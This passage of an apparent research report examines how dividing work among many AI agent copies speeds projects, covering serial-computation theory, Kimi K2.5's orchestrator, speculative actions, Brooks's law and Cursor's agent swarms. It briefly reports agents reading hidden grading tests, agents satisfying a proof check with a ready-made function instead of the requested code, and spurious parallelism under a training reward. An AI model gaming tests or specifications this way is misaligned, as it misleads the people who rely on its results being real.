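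The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the final output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each depends on earlier ones. If this problem had a highly parallel method, so would every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers therefore believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved this.

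Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of manageable size can solve it in a small number of layers, meaning a number that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A player can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

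Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, requires longer chains of computation, not just more parallel computation. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps for each word it produces, but it can do more by writing out its reasoning. They cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same total amount of text.

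That comparison shows that voting is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. Voters never build on one another's partial results, so the comparison doesn't rule out dividing a mathematical problem among copies. The team of agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem split statements into smaller ones and built on one another's work.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also has limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may work for most cases in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and can be easier to compute in parallel.

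There are further reasons for caution in applying this theory to projects. It describes how the time grows as a problem gets larger, so it does not rule out a tenfold or hundredfold speedup on a problem of a given size. A sequential calculation can also be fast. A processor can carry out a billion simple steps one after another in about a second, which would not matter to a project lasting months. A chain of twenty experiments has far fewer steps, but if each takes a week, it would delay the project much more. Copies can also take turns on a long chain of reasoning if each passes on its results, so an inherently serial problem takes time but does not necessarily require one long-running agent.

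The theory implies that there is probably no general method for turning a long chain of reasoning into many short ones. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a thousand copies thinking for an hour each can do everything one copy could do in a thousand hours.

Some calculations that look sequential can be done in parallel. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) studies calculations in which each state of a system follows from the one before. An algorithm can guess the whole sequence of states, then repeatedly correct all of it at once. The number of rounds needed depends on whether the system is predictable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away. For predictable systems, the time grows at worst with the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length, rather than with the length itself.

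In an unpredictable system, small errors grow. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) gives the weather as an example. Forecasts are accurate for only a few days, and even much better measurements of today's weather extend that range only slightly. Similarly, copies working on a project may be able to start later steps from a rough idea of the earlier results if small errors will not matter much, but not if the whole plan depends on getting those results exactly right.

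### How Kimi K2.5 learned to shorten the critical path

Moonshot AI has used the critical path to train an orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the company's Kimi Team, describes a model that learns when to divide a task and what to give each sub-agent. According to Kimi's website announcement, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator because training all the agents together was likely to be unstable, and because it is hard to tell which agents in a large group deserve credit or blame for a right or wrong answer.

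The team limited the orchestrator by the number of "critical steps" it used rather than the total number of steps. A task runs in stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. The measure is:

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. Adding a fourth sub-agent with its own 20-step job would not change the critical-step count. Splitting the 30-step job into two independent halves would reduce the count to 16.

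This measure can be higher than the true critical path because it assumes that the orchestrator waits for a whole group to finish before moving on. For example, two separate chains might each take 40 steps, one with a 10-step job followed by a 30-step job, the other with a 30-step job followed by a 10-step job. If the orchestrator runs both first jobs as one stage and both second jobs as the next, the sub-agents' part of the count is 30 + 30 = 60.

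Having sub-agents available did not mean that the orchestrator would use them. In a failure that the team calls serial collapse, it falls back on doing all the work itself. The team countered this with the reward used in training, a score that the orchestrator learns to increase:

reward = a × (starting sub-agents) + b × (subtasks completed) + (quality of the final result)

The first term encourages the orchestrator to try working in parallel. By itself, it would also encourage "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The second term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents complete. During training, the team reduced a and b to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

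The team measured the time savings on WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent collects many pieces of information from many sources. The swarm reached a score of 30% in a third of the time a single agent needed. Reaching 70% took the single agent about four times as long as reaching 30%, and the swarm was 4.5 times faster than the single agent at that higher score.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. Much of that gap came from how the single agent handled its limited working memory. When it discarded old material as the memory filled up, its score rose to 74.9%.

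Few tasks divide as well as WideSearch, where one search seldom depends on another, and the team also trained the orchestrator on tasks designed to favour parallel work. Under the team's formula, more sub-agents would help even on WideSearch only if they reduced the orchestrator's own steps or shortened the slowest search in a stage.

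## Spending spare copies on guesses, alternatives and retries

Once every step that is ready to start has a copy working on it, extra copies can only do work that may turn out to be unnecessary. They can start later steps by guessing the results of earlier ones, try several methods when nobody knows which will work, or repeat a step in case one attempt fails. Guesses and alternative methods can make a project finish sooner, while retries mostly make it more likely to succeed.

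### Guessing ahead

Suppose a project is a chain of week-long experiments. Each has ten possible results, and the result determines how to set up the next experiment. While one copy runs the first experiment, ten more can run the second, one for each result the first might have. Another hundred can run the third, one for each combination of the two earlier results. At the end of the week, the real results show which three of these 111 experiments had the right setup. The project has done three weeks' work in one week and wasted 108 experiments.

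If each step has b possible results, running d steps at once takes:

copies = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1)

Each extra step multiplies the number of copies needed by roughly b, the number of possible results per step. With ten possible results per step, six steps require 111,111 copies and seven require more than 1.1 million, so a team of a million can cover only six. With two possible results per step, the same team could cover 19 steps.

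Copies can also follow only the likeliest result. Suppose a model can predict the result of each step with probability q of being right. One copy runs the first step, a second runs the next step on the predicted result, and so on down a single line. The first copy's work is always useful, the second's is useful with probability q, and the third's only if both predictions were right, which has probability q². With d copies, the average number of useful steps in a round is:

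useful steps = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(d−1) = (1 − q^d)/(1 − q)

The copies then discard everything after the first wrong prediction and start a new line from there.

| Chance that each prediction is right | 3 copies | 10 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 9.6 | 100 |

Ten copies working from predictions that are right 90% of the time complete more steps per round than a million copies that try to cover every result. Raising the accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the maximum number of steps per round tenfold, while going from a million copies to ten million adds only one step. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction, because predictions further ahead rest on earlier guesses and will probably be less accurate.

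Computer processors have long guessed ahead in this way, by running instructions before they know whether the program will need them. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents. In one experiment, two copies of GPT-5 played chess, which is slow because each player normally starts working on a move only when its turn comes. While one player chose its move, a version of the model that was set to reason only briefly predicted three likely moves, and the opponent began working on a reply to each. One of the three predictions was right 54.7% of the time, which cut the playing time by 19.5%. The system discarded wrong predictions, so they did not affect the game.

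The chess system looked only one step ahead, so a round could cover at most two moves and even perfect guesses could save no more than half the time. If all moves took equally long and guessing took no time, an accuracy of 54.7% would save about 35%. The real saving was smaller, partly because a correct guess helps little when the next move is easy. Ye and colleagues calculate that guessing many steps ahead would remove the 50% limit, but a wrong guess would then waste more work. They also found that following only the guesses that a predictor rated more than 50% likely to be right saved more time and cost less than always following one or two.

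The guesses were less accurate on more practical tasks. In simulated customer service, the guessing models predicted between 22% and 38% of the agent's requests to the shop's computer system. On questions that required a series of Wikipedia searches, one of three guesses was correct in up to 46% of cases.

Experience can improve the predictions. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a guessing model records of earlier tasks, including its own mistakes. In a simulation of household chores, its accuracy rose from 16% to 40%. They estimate that the time saved rose from about 28% to over 50%, but that estimate is generous because it assumes every correct guess saves a whole call to the main model. The chores were also very repetitive, and when the agent had to use a variety of websites, accuracy rose only from 20% to 24%. Even at 40% accuracy, a single line of guesses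 cannot complete more than 1.7 steps per round on average, however many copies work on it.

Guessing ahead is safe only when a wrong guess does no harm or the system can undo it. A copy can look up an order on a guess, for example, but it should not cancel one. Li and colleagues therefore let their system guess ahead only with actions from a fixed list, all of which read information without changing it.

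Copies can act on a guess immediately if a later decision can overwrite it. Ye and colleagues had a fast model adjust a setting of the Linux operating system every second, while a slower model made a more careful choice every 10 to 15 seconds. Together they found the best setting in about 13 seconds, while the slower model alone took about 200 seconds. The total cost fell from 2.18 cents to 0.17 cents because the search ended sooner.

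Whether a guess is worth making depends on how long copies would otherwise wait and how much work a mistake would waste. In the example software project, copies could start the eight modules from a draft specification. That would save at most 20 of the project's 300 hours, and an error in the draft could waste up to 800 hours of work. If computing power is cheap and a deadline is close, guessing may still be worthwhile.

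### Trying several methods at once

Some projects are slow because nobody knows at the start which method will work. Richard Nelson, an economist at the research institute RAND, studied this problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

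In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recounts an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case development takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, development takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and then develop a good one, if there is one.

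With n prototypes, the chance that none is good is 0.6^n, so the averages are:

months = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n

cost in millions of dollars = 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6^n

| Prototypes built at once | Average months | Average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 88 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 104 |
| 10 | 40.2 | 150 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often lets the air force avoid an expensive development. Building more than two shortens the project further but raises its cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of development.

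Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the air force abandons a poor design and builds another prototype, up to a limit of three, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, less than under any of the parallel plans, but the average time rises to 65.7 months, longer than under any of them. Building in sequence becomes more attractive if each attempt teaches something that improves the next, while building in parallel benefits if attempts can learn from one another while they are under way.

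AI copies make parallel attempts more attractive when an attempt consists mostly of thinking or writing software, because an extra attempt then requires only more computing power. They make much less difference when each attempt requires physical equipment, such as an aircraft.

The atomic bomb project shows that it can be hard to pick a method in advance. In 1942, the US authorities supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, using centrifuges looked like one of the best methods, but it proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. They carried the other four methods through to production.

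### How COVID-19 vaccine developers overlapped their steps

The COVID-19 vaccine programmes both tried alternative methods and guessed ahead. A vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US government's auditors. *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19* gives the previous record, from laboratory to introduction, as four years. In 2020, the first vaccinations in the United States came in December, 11 months after the release of the virus's genetic sequence in January.

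The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six vaccine candidates that used three technologies. *From Bench to the Clinic* reports that about a third of infectious disease vaccines that enter human trials eventually reach the public. If each of the six had independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success would have been about 91%.

The six vaccine candidates were not fully independent, however. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that they all trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. Using three technologies protected the programme if one of them failed, but not if the spike protein was the wrong target. By the end of January 2021, US regulators had authorised two of the six for emergency use, and another had not yet started its final-stage trial.

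Developers also started steps early by combining or overlapping trial phases, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials. They began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, which was a guess about a single result. A wrong guess would have wasted money without exposing the public to a failed vaccine. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that starting large trials and building factories so early was much riskier financially than usual.

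The US government took on much of that risk. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the programme's total purchase orders at $29.2 billion, but not all of that money was at risk. Pfizer, for example, would receive $2 billion for 100 million doses only if it produced a working vaccine.

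Some waits remained. Five of the six candidates needed two doses, 21 or 28 days apart, and more researchers could not have shortened that gap. The first two authorisations relied on a median of two months of follow-up. Manufacturers also waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week before the pandemic.

King (2024), in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, found that manufacturing and related regulatory work were on the critical path for almost every vaccine. Regulators worldwide had authorised 32 vaccines by the end of 2021, but 27 of them had little effect on the course of the pandemic. The other five came from companies that could quickly produce very large quantities. Pfizer, for instance, had no time to design larger equipment for one key step, so it ran many small mixers side by side.

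Overlapping the steps was only one reason for the speed. King also credits earlier research on related viruses, existing vaccine technologies, faster regulatory reviews and the large number of infections, which let trials reach a result sooner. The difference between ten years and 11 months therefore overstates what other projects could gain from overlap alone.

### Racing several teams of agents

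Running several AI agents on the same task can save time even when any of them could finish it, because some routes to the answer are shorter. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, tested this with M1-Parallel, a system that starts several teams of agents on one task, accepts the first answer and stops the other teams.

The test used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need several steps and tools such as a web browser. All the teams used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One question required the coordinates of US presidents' birthplaces. A team might scroll through a long Wikipedia page to find the towns, or use a website that lists them and write a short program to look up the coordinates. On the easiest group of questions, the fastest of three teams averaged 125 seconds and five steps, while the slowest averaged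 301 seconds and 12 steps.

| Teams | Speed compared with one team | Cost compared with one team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| 5 | 1.8 to 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Cost rose more slowly than the number of teams because the losing teams stopped early. Accuracy stayed about the same. Racing worked by picking out a shorter chain of dependent steps; none of the teams divided a chain up. The gain therefore depends on how much the teams' routes differ, and the fourth and fifth teams added little.

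Zhang and colleagues also tried to get more variety by telling the system to make each plan different from the earlier ones. On the easiest questions, the only group they used for this comparison, the instruction did no better than asking for a plan several times independently. Some of the deliberately different plans contained unnecessary steps.

In another version of the system, all the teams finished and a model combined their answers. Three teams solved about nine more of the 165 questions than one team did, but cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much and were usually slower. A perfect judge that picked a correct answer whenever any team had found one would have solved more questions than the model did.

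### Retrying steps that fail

A long chain of steps can fail even when each step is reliable. If a copy has a 99% chance of completing each of 1,000 steps correctly, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose that three copies attempt each step and a *checker*, such as a set of tests, reliably identifies a correct result. If the copies fail independently, all three fail at a given step one time in a million, and the chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. But if a tenth of the failures are shared, perhaps because every copy misreads an instruction in the same way, all three fail at one step in a thousand, and the chain's chance of success falls to about 37%.

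| Attempts per step | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 90% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 37% |

When copies fail together, adding more soon stops helping. An unreliable checker has a similar effect. If the copies fail independently but the checker accepts one in ten wrong results, three attempts per step give the chain a 36% chance of success.

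The amount of extra work also depends on how often the checker can be used. If it can test only the finished project, a team would need about 23,000 complete runs, on average, to get one success. If it can test the work after every 100 steps, each block succeeds 37% of the time, so the team does about 2.7 times the work of a single run on average. If it can test every step, and a copy retries only after a failure, the extra work is about 1%.

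A reliable check on every step therefore helps the project more than thousands of extra copies. Some software projects have such a check because an existing program already does the same job, as when a team of agents tried to build a C compiler. But retries do not shorten the chain, so 1,000 one-hour steps still take at least 1,000 hours.

### Longer runs or more attempts

When an agent has not yet succeeded, its developers can let it continue or start another from the beginning. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using agents that had to write short programs and prove them correct. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify each line of an argument. An agent submitted its work, read the error messages and tried again.

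For a fixed number of calls to the model, the best limit was between 6 and 16 rounds per attempt. On one set of problems, GPT-5 did better with two attempts than with one long attempt once the budget exceeded 22 calls.

By contrast, a single attempt remained the better choice up to 1,200 calls for a system that divided each proof into smaller goals and gave them to separate agents. When an agent changed the program, the system kept any finished proofs that still applied. Continuing a long attempt is probably more worthwhile when the system can save verified progress, much as checks after every 100 steps save the earlier blocks of a chain.

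Dividing the work did not always produce better results. On the Verina benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the problems with 16 independent attempts and 67% with the system that divided proofs. That system did verify Heapsort, a difficult sorting algorithm, using 357 agents, but only after the researchers split the algorithm into three parts by hand.

Even Lean could not check everything the researchers wanted. They had asked for programs that update stored values step by step, but many agents instead wrapped a ready-made function in a few lines of code and gave a valid proof that this was correct. When the researchers added a language model to reject such answers, GPT-5's success rate in one test fell from 75% to 52%.

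### Combining long runs without a reliable checker

Many tasks have no checker, so someone has to choose among answers that may all look plausible. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared ways of doing this. They ran eight copies of an agent on each question and let each copy use a search tool or web browser up to 100 times. Another agent, AggAgent, then looked at the eight answers and searched the run records for evidence before writing its own.

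For GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model, the results on 150 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One run | 27% |
| Most common of eight answers | 33% |
| Answer given with the most confidence | 51% |
| AggAgent | 56% |
| At least one of the eight answers is correct | 59% |

Voting worked badly because the correct answer was often in the minority. AggAgent did nearly as well as a perfect judge and added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs. But eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, and the answer was not ready until the slowest run finished.

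Combining runs helped more when the task was to write a long answer. On a set of difficult medical questions, the model's average score was 9% for a single run, 10% when choosing the most confident of the eight answers, and 28% with AggAgent. The answers tended to have different strengths, so choosing one lost the good parts of the others.

The BrowseComp results also give a rough idea of how often copies fail together. If each run had an independent 27% chance of success on every question, at least one of the eight would have been correct about 92% of the time. The actual figure was 59%, so all eight copies failed on 41% of the questions. Repeating the attempt with the same model therefore helps much less than the independent calculation predicts, though the comparison does not show whether the copies made the same mistake or the questions were too hard for the model.

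Having a different model combine the runs can sometimes help. On a related benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, Lee and colleagues used a stronger model, which answered more questions correctly than a perfect judge could have by choosing among the eight answers.

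## Brooks's law and the cost of coordinating copies

Most of the calculations so far leave out coordination overhead. The best-known account of it is *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. It contains the rule now known as Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

Brooks gave three reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, which takes time from the people who teach them. The team has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what it has already done. Larger teams also have to communicate more. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so three people form three pairs, eight form 28 and a hundred form 4,950.

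In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work that month. Five trained people can do only five of the remaining seven person-months in the fourth month, so they miss the deadline.

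Without the newcomers, the original three would have finished at the end of the fifth month. The larger team finishes later than that only if redividing the work, extra testing and extra conversations add more than three person-months of work. Brooks thought this much extra work was common but admitted that the law was a gross simplification.

### Evidence from open-source software

Researchers have tested the idea behind Brooks's law on open-source projects, whose public records show who changed which lines of code and when. They disagree about the result.

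A 2016 study by Ingo Scholtes and colleagues covered 58 large projects with more than 30,000 contributors. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports that the study found output per person fell as teams grew, and that this decline was related to how much more people edited one another's code. Psychologists call such a decline the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who observed it in groups.

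Didier Sornette and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (2014). In the projects they studied, total output tended to grow faster than the team. Maillart and Sornette replied to Scholtes's later study in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), arguing that the two groups had looked at different kinds of project. Most of Sornette's projects had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50.

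*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. Scholtes's method showed output per person falling in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample, and Sornette's method showed it rising in 55 of Scholtes's 58. The choice of projects therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement.

Gut and Goldman found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's method appears to have discarded statistically weak results, which removed many of the projects' smaller effects and raised the average. Scholtes's method counted code that a few founders had probably written before putting the project online, which made small early teams look unusually productive. Correcting both biases and using all the projects still left about half of the original gap.

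The largest of these studies supports Scholtes, who co-wrote it. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 projects with between two and 1,711 contributors, chosen to represent every range of team sizes. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team lowered average output per person by 22% to 30%. People were also much less productive in teams where they mostly edited other people's code.

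This result is weaker than Brooks's law. If each person produces 70% to 78% as much as before, a team of twice the size still produces 40% to 56% more in total. The studies also measured how much code people changed, not when projects finished. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who contributed code within a 42-week window as a team member, so occasional contributors may account for part of the fall in output per person.

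The numbers also depend on the software that extracts them. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of software teams with four extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one of them.

Brooks also proposed a remedy, the "surgical team", in which a few highly skilled programmers write most of the code and everyone else supports them. Some evidence for it comes from a study by Murić and colleagues, described by Gut and Goldman, which found that small open-source teams were more productive where a few people did most of the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents, to limit how many of them have to communicate.

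### Which of Brooks's causes apply to AI copies

Copies largely avoid one cause of Brooks's law, the need to train new workers. A new copy has the same general knowledge as the others, and a system can start it with the full record of what another copy has read and decided. Programmers call this *forking* a session. The new copy can begin at once, and no experienced copy has to stop work to teach it.

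Many systems do not fork, however, and give a new copy only a short description of its job. The copy then has to reconstruct the rest by reading files, and ten copies may all read the same ones. But forking the full record can make a copy work worse if the record is long. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared an agent that continued one long conversation with a series of new sessions that each inherited the code but not the conversation. On all three programs tested, the new sessions made faster progress early on. The long session tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

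Redividing the work takes less effort with copies, because an orchestrator can give a new copy a half-finished job along with the record of the work so far. But someone still has to decide where one job ends and the next begins, and what each copy may assume about the others' work.

Copies also still have to communicate, although communication grows less steeply than the number of pairs. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and file change in 1,902 runs of small programming tasks by teams of up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, they split a program's specification into four parts and gave the parts to different agents. In another, each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain and had to agree with its neighbours on how the steps would connect.

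At first, the number of messages grew almost with the square of the team size, as Brooks's count of pairs suggests. But much of this growth came from a round of introductions at the start of each run. The number of messages levelled off in the largest teams because the agents began to address everyone at once. The chain needed far fewer conversations than the divided specification, since most agents only had to talk to their neighbours.

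Extra agents added messages even when they had nothing to do. When eight agents shared a specification split into four parts, the four without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

On the divided specification, eight agents produced about 42% less text when they wrote information down once instead of repeating it in messages. On the chain, where files already carried most of the information, requiring agents to use shared files only added work. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not reliably affect success.

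In the most instructive failure, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation, and the result was wrong in all ten runs. The agents had to choose between rounding the amounts at every step and rounding once at the end. The amount of communication had little to do with the failure. The agents discussed the choice in every run but never settled it, because it fell between two agents' jobs and neither was responsible for it. One agent writing all eight steps could have chosen a rule and kept to it.

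The success rates from the main runs call for some caution because agents found and read the hidden tests used to grade them. Destefanis and Aste therefore repeated the key conditions with the tests removed, and the results on coordinators and shared files held up.

Forking does not prevent conflicts like the one over rounding. Two copies agree completely when one is forked from the other, but after that each makes decisions the other cannot see. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents organise themselves instead of assigning tasks in advance, the teams made conflicting changes, spent effort on communication and had to wait for slow members.

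Copies tend to overlook the same things, more so than Brooks's programmers did. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that gave agents different expert roles and let them discuss a question. The agents all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Agreement is fine when the answer is right, but it makes a second copy's review less useful than a second person's. A team of agents with no special roles was slightly more accurate than the team with expert roles.

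### When more copies slow a project down

In Amdahl's formula, an extra copy can be useless but never harmful. In 1993, the computer performance specialist Neil Gunther extended the formula to cover harm as well. Gunther's point, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) describes it, was that in a large system the coordination an added unit requires can exceed the work it does. With N copies, the formula is:

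speedup = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The number a measures contention, the time copies spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) lists locks and steps that must happen in sequence as typical sources. The number b measures the work of keeping the copies' information consistent. Since N(N − 1) is twice the number of pairs, this part of the formula grows as fast as the number of conversations in Brooks's argument. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's, with a as the serial share.

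The effect is easier to see in the finishing time, as a fraction of the time one copy would need:

time = a + (1 − a)/N + b(N − 1)

The first two terms are Amdahl's. The third adds a fixed delay for every extra copy. Early copies save more time than they cost, but each one saves less than the last, and beyond a certain size the team gets slower. The best size is:

N = √((1 − a)/b)

The example project takes one copy 1,000 hours and has a serial share of 0.2. Suppose that every copy after the first adds one hour to the finishing time, which makes b 0.001, and that the copies can divide the modules as finely as they like:

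| Copies | Hours without the extra delay | Hours with the extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 300 | 307 |
| 28 | 229 | 256 |
| 100 | 208 | 307 |
| 1,000 | 201 | 1,200 |

A team of 28 copies finishes soonest. A hundred copies finish no sooner than eight, and a thousand take longer than one. An hour of coordination per copy adds little to a small team's total time, so a trial with eight copies would give little warning of the slowdown with a thousand.

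The formula assumes that b stays the same as the team grows, but a team can change how it communicates. A hundred agents have 4,950 connections if they all talk to one another, and only 99 if one of them is an orchestrator and the rest talk only to it. This lowers b, but it may raise a if agents have to queue for the orchestrator. Adding layers of orchestrators shortens the queue, though information then has to pass through more agents.

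### How Cursor reorganised its agents

Cursor, the company whose agents later rebuilt SQLite, tried several of these arrangements for running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company wanted to see how far agents could get with projects that usually take human teams months.

In the first version, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To stop two agents claiming the same task, the system used a lock, which was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, most agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three.

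Gunther's formula gives a rough idea of how severe this was. If waiting for the lock caused all of the slowdown, so that b is zero, a speedup of 3 from twenty agents implies an a of 0.30, and a speedup of 2 implies 0.47. The maximum speedup is then between about 2 and 3.4, however many agents join. The team had therefore gained nearly all of the possible speedup before it reached twenty agents.

However, one measurement cannot separate the two costs. If the whole loss had come from keeping agents consistent (a = 0), the same figures would put b between 0.015 and 0.024. The best team would then have had six to eight agents and done the work of about four, so removing agents would have sped up the project. Lin's description of agents waiting for the lock fits the first explanation better.

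Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and broke less often, but no agent was responsible for the project as a whole, so the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The code kept changing for long periods without getting much closer to the goal.

The version that worked gave agents different jobs. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Workers each took one task, finished it and submitted the result, without talking to other workers or considering the wider project. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle began with fresh sessions. Cursor had also added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.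 The workers could resolve most conflicts themselves.

With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that they changed the same version of the code with few conflicts. Outsiders at first had reason to doubt the result, because the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison (2026) compiled the browser and opened some pages, reporting the results in a blog post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The pages were readable and looked mostly right, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button.

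In another project, agents moved Cursor's own product from Solid to React, two frameworks for building web interfaces. This took over three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new version passed Cursor's automatic tests, but people still needed to review it carefully.

These results show that large teams of agents can keep a project going for weeks. Cursor did not report how long one agent or a smaller team would have taken on the same projects, so it is unclear how much time the extra agents saved. The number of lines of code is a poor substitute for that comparison, because agents can write a lot of code that a better design would not need.

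Like Brooks's solution, Cursor's limits who has to talk to whom, but it depends on planners finding tasks that workers can finish without consulting one another. Building a browser involves many such tasks, partly because published standards describe how pages should behave, and the agents had copies of those standards in their files.

### A rule for when to divide the work

An orchestrator can estimate before it starts whether dividing a set of tasks will save time. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, present a system that does this. It first draws a dependency graph and sorts the tasks into layers, so that the tasks in each layer depend only on earlier layers. For each layer, it compares the time one agent would need for all the tasks in turn with the time several agents would need together. Dividing the layer is worthwhile only if:

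slowest task + re-exploration + alignment < sum of all tasks

Re-exploration is the time agents spend rediscovering what the orchestrator already knows. Alignment is the time spent making their separate results fit together. A single agent spends no time on either because it remembers its earlier decisions.

In the example project, the eight modules form one layer. One copy would need 800 hours for them, and the slowest module takes 100, so dividing them saves time as long as re-exploration and alignment delay the project by less than 700 hours. Suppose each copy spends 20 hours working out what the specification means, and reconciling the modules takes another 60. The layer then takes 180 hours and the whole project 380, instead of 300 without these delays. Dividing the modules is still clearly right, though the speedup falls from 3.3 to 2.6. The rule counts only elapsed time, not the total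 computing time, which includes 160 hours for eight copies to each do the same 20 hours of reading.

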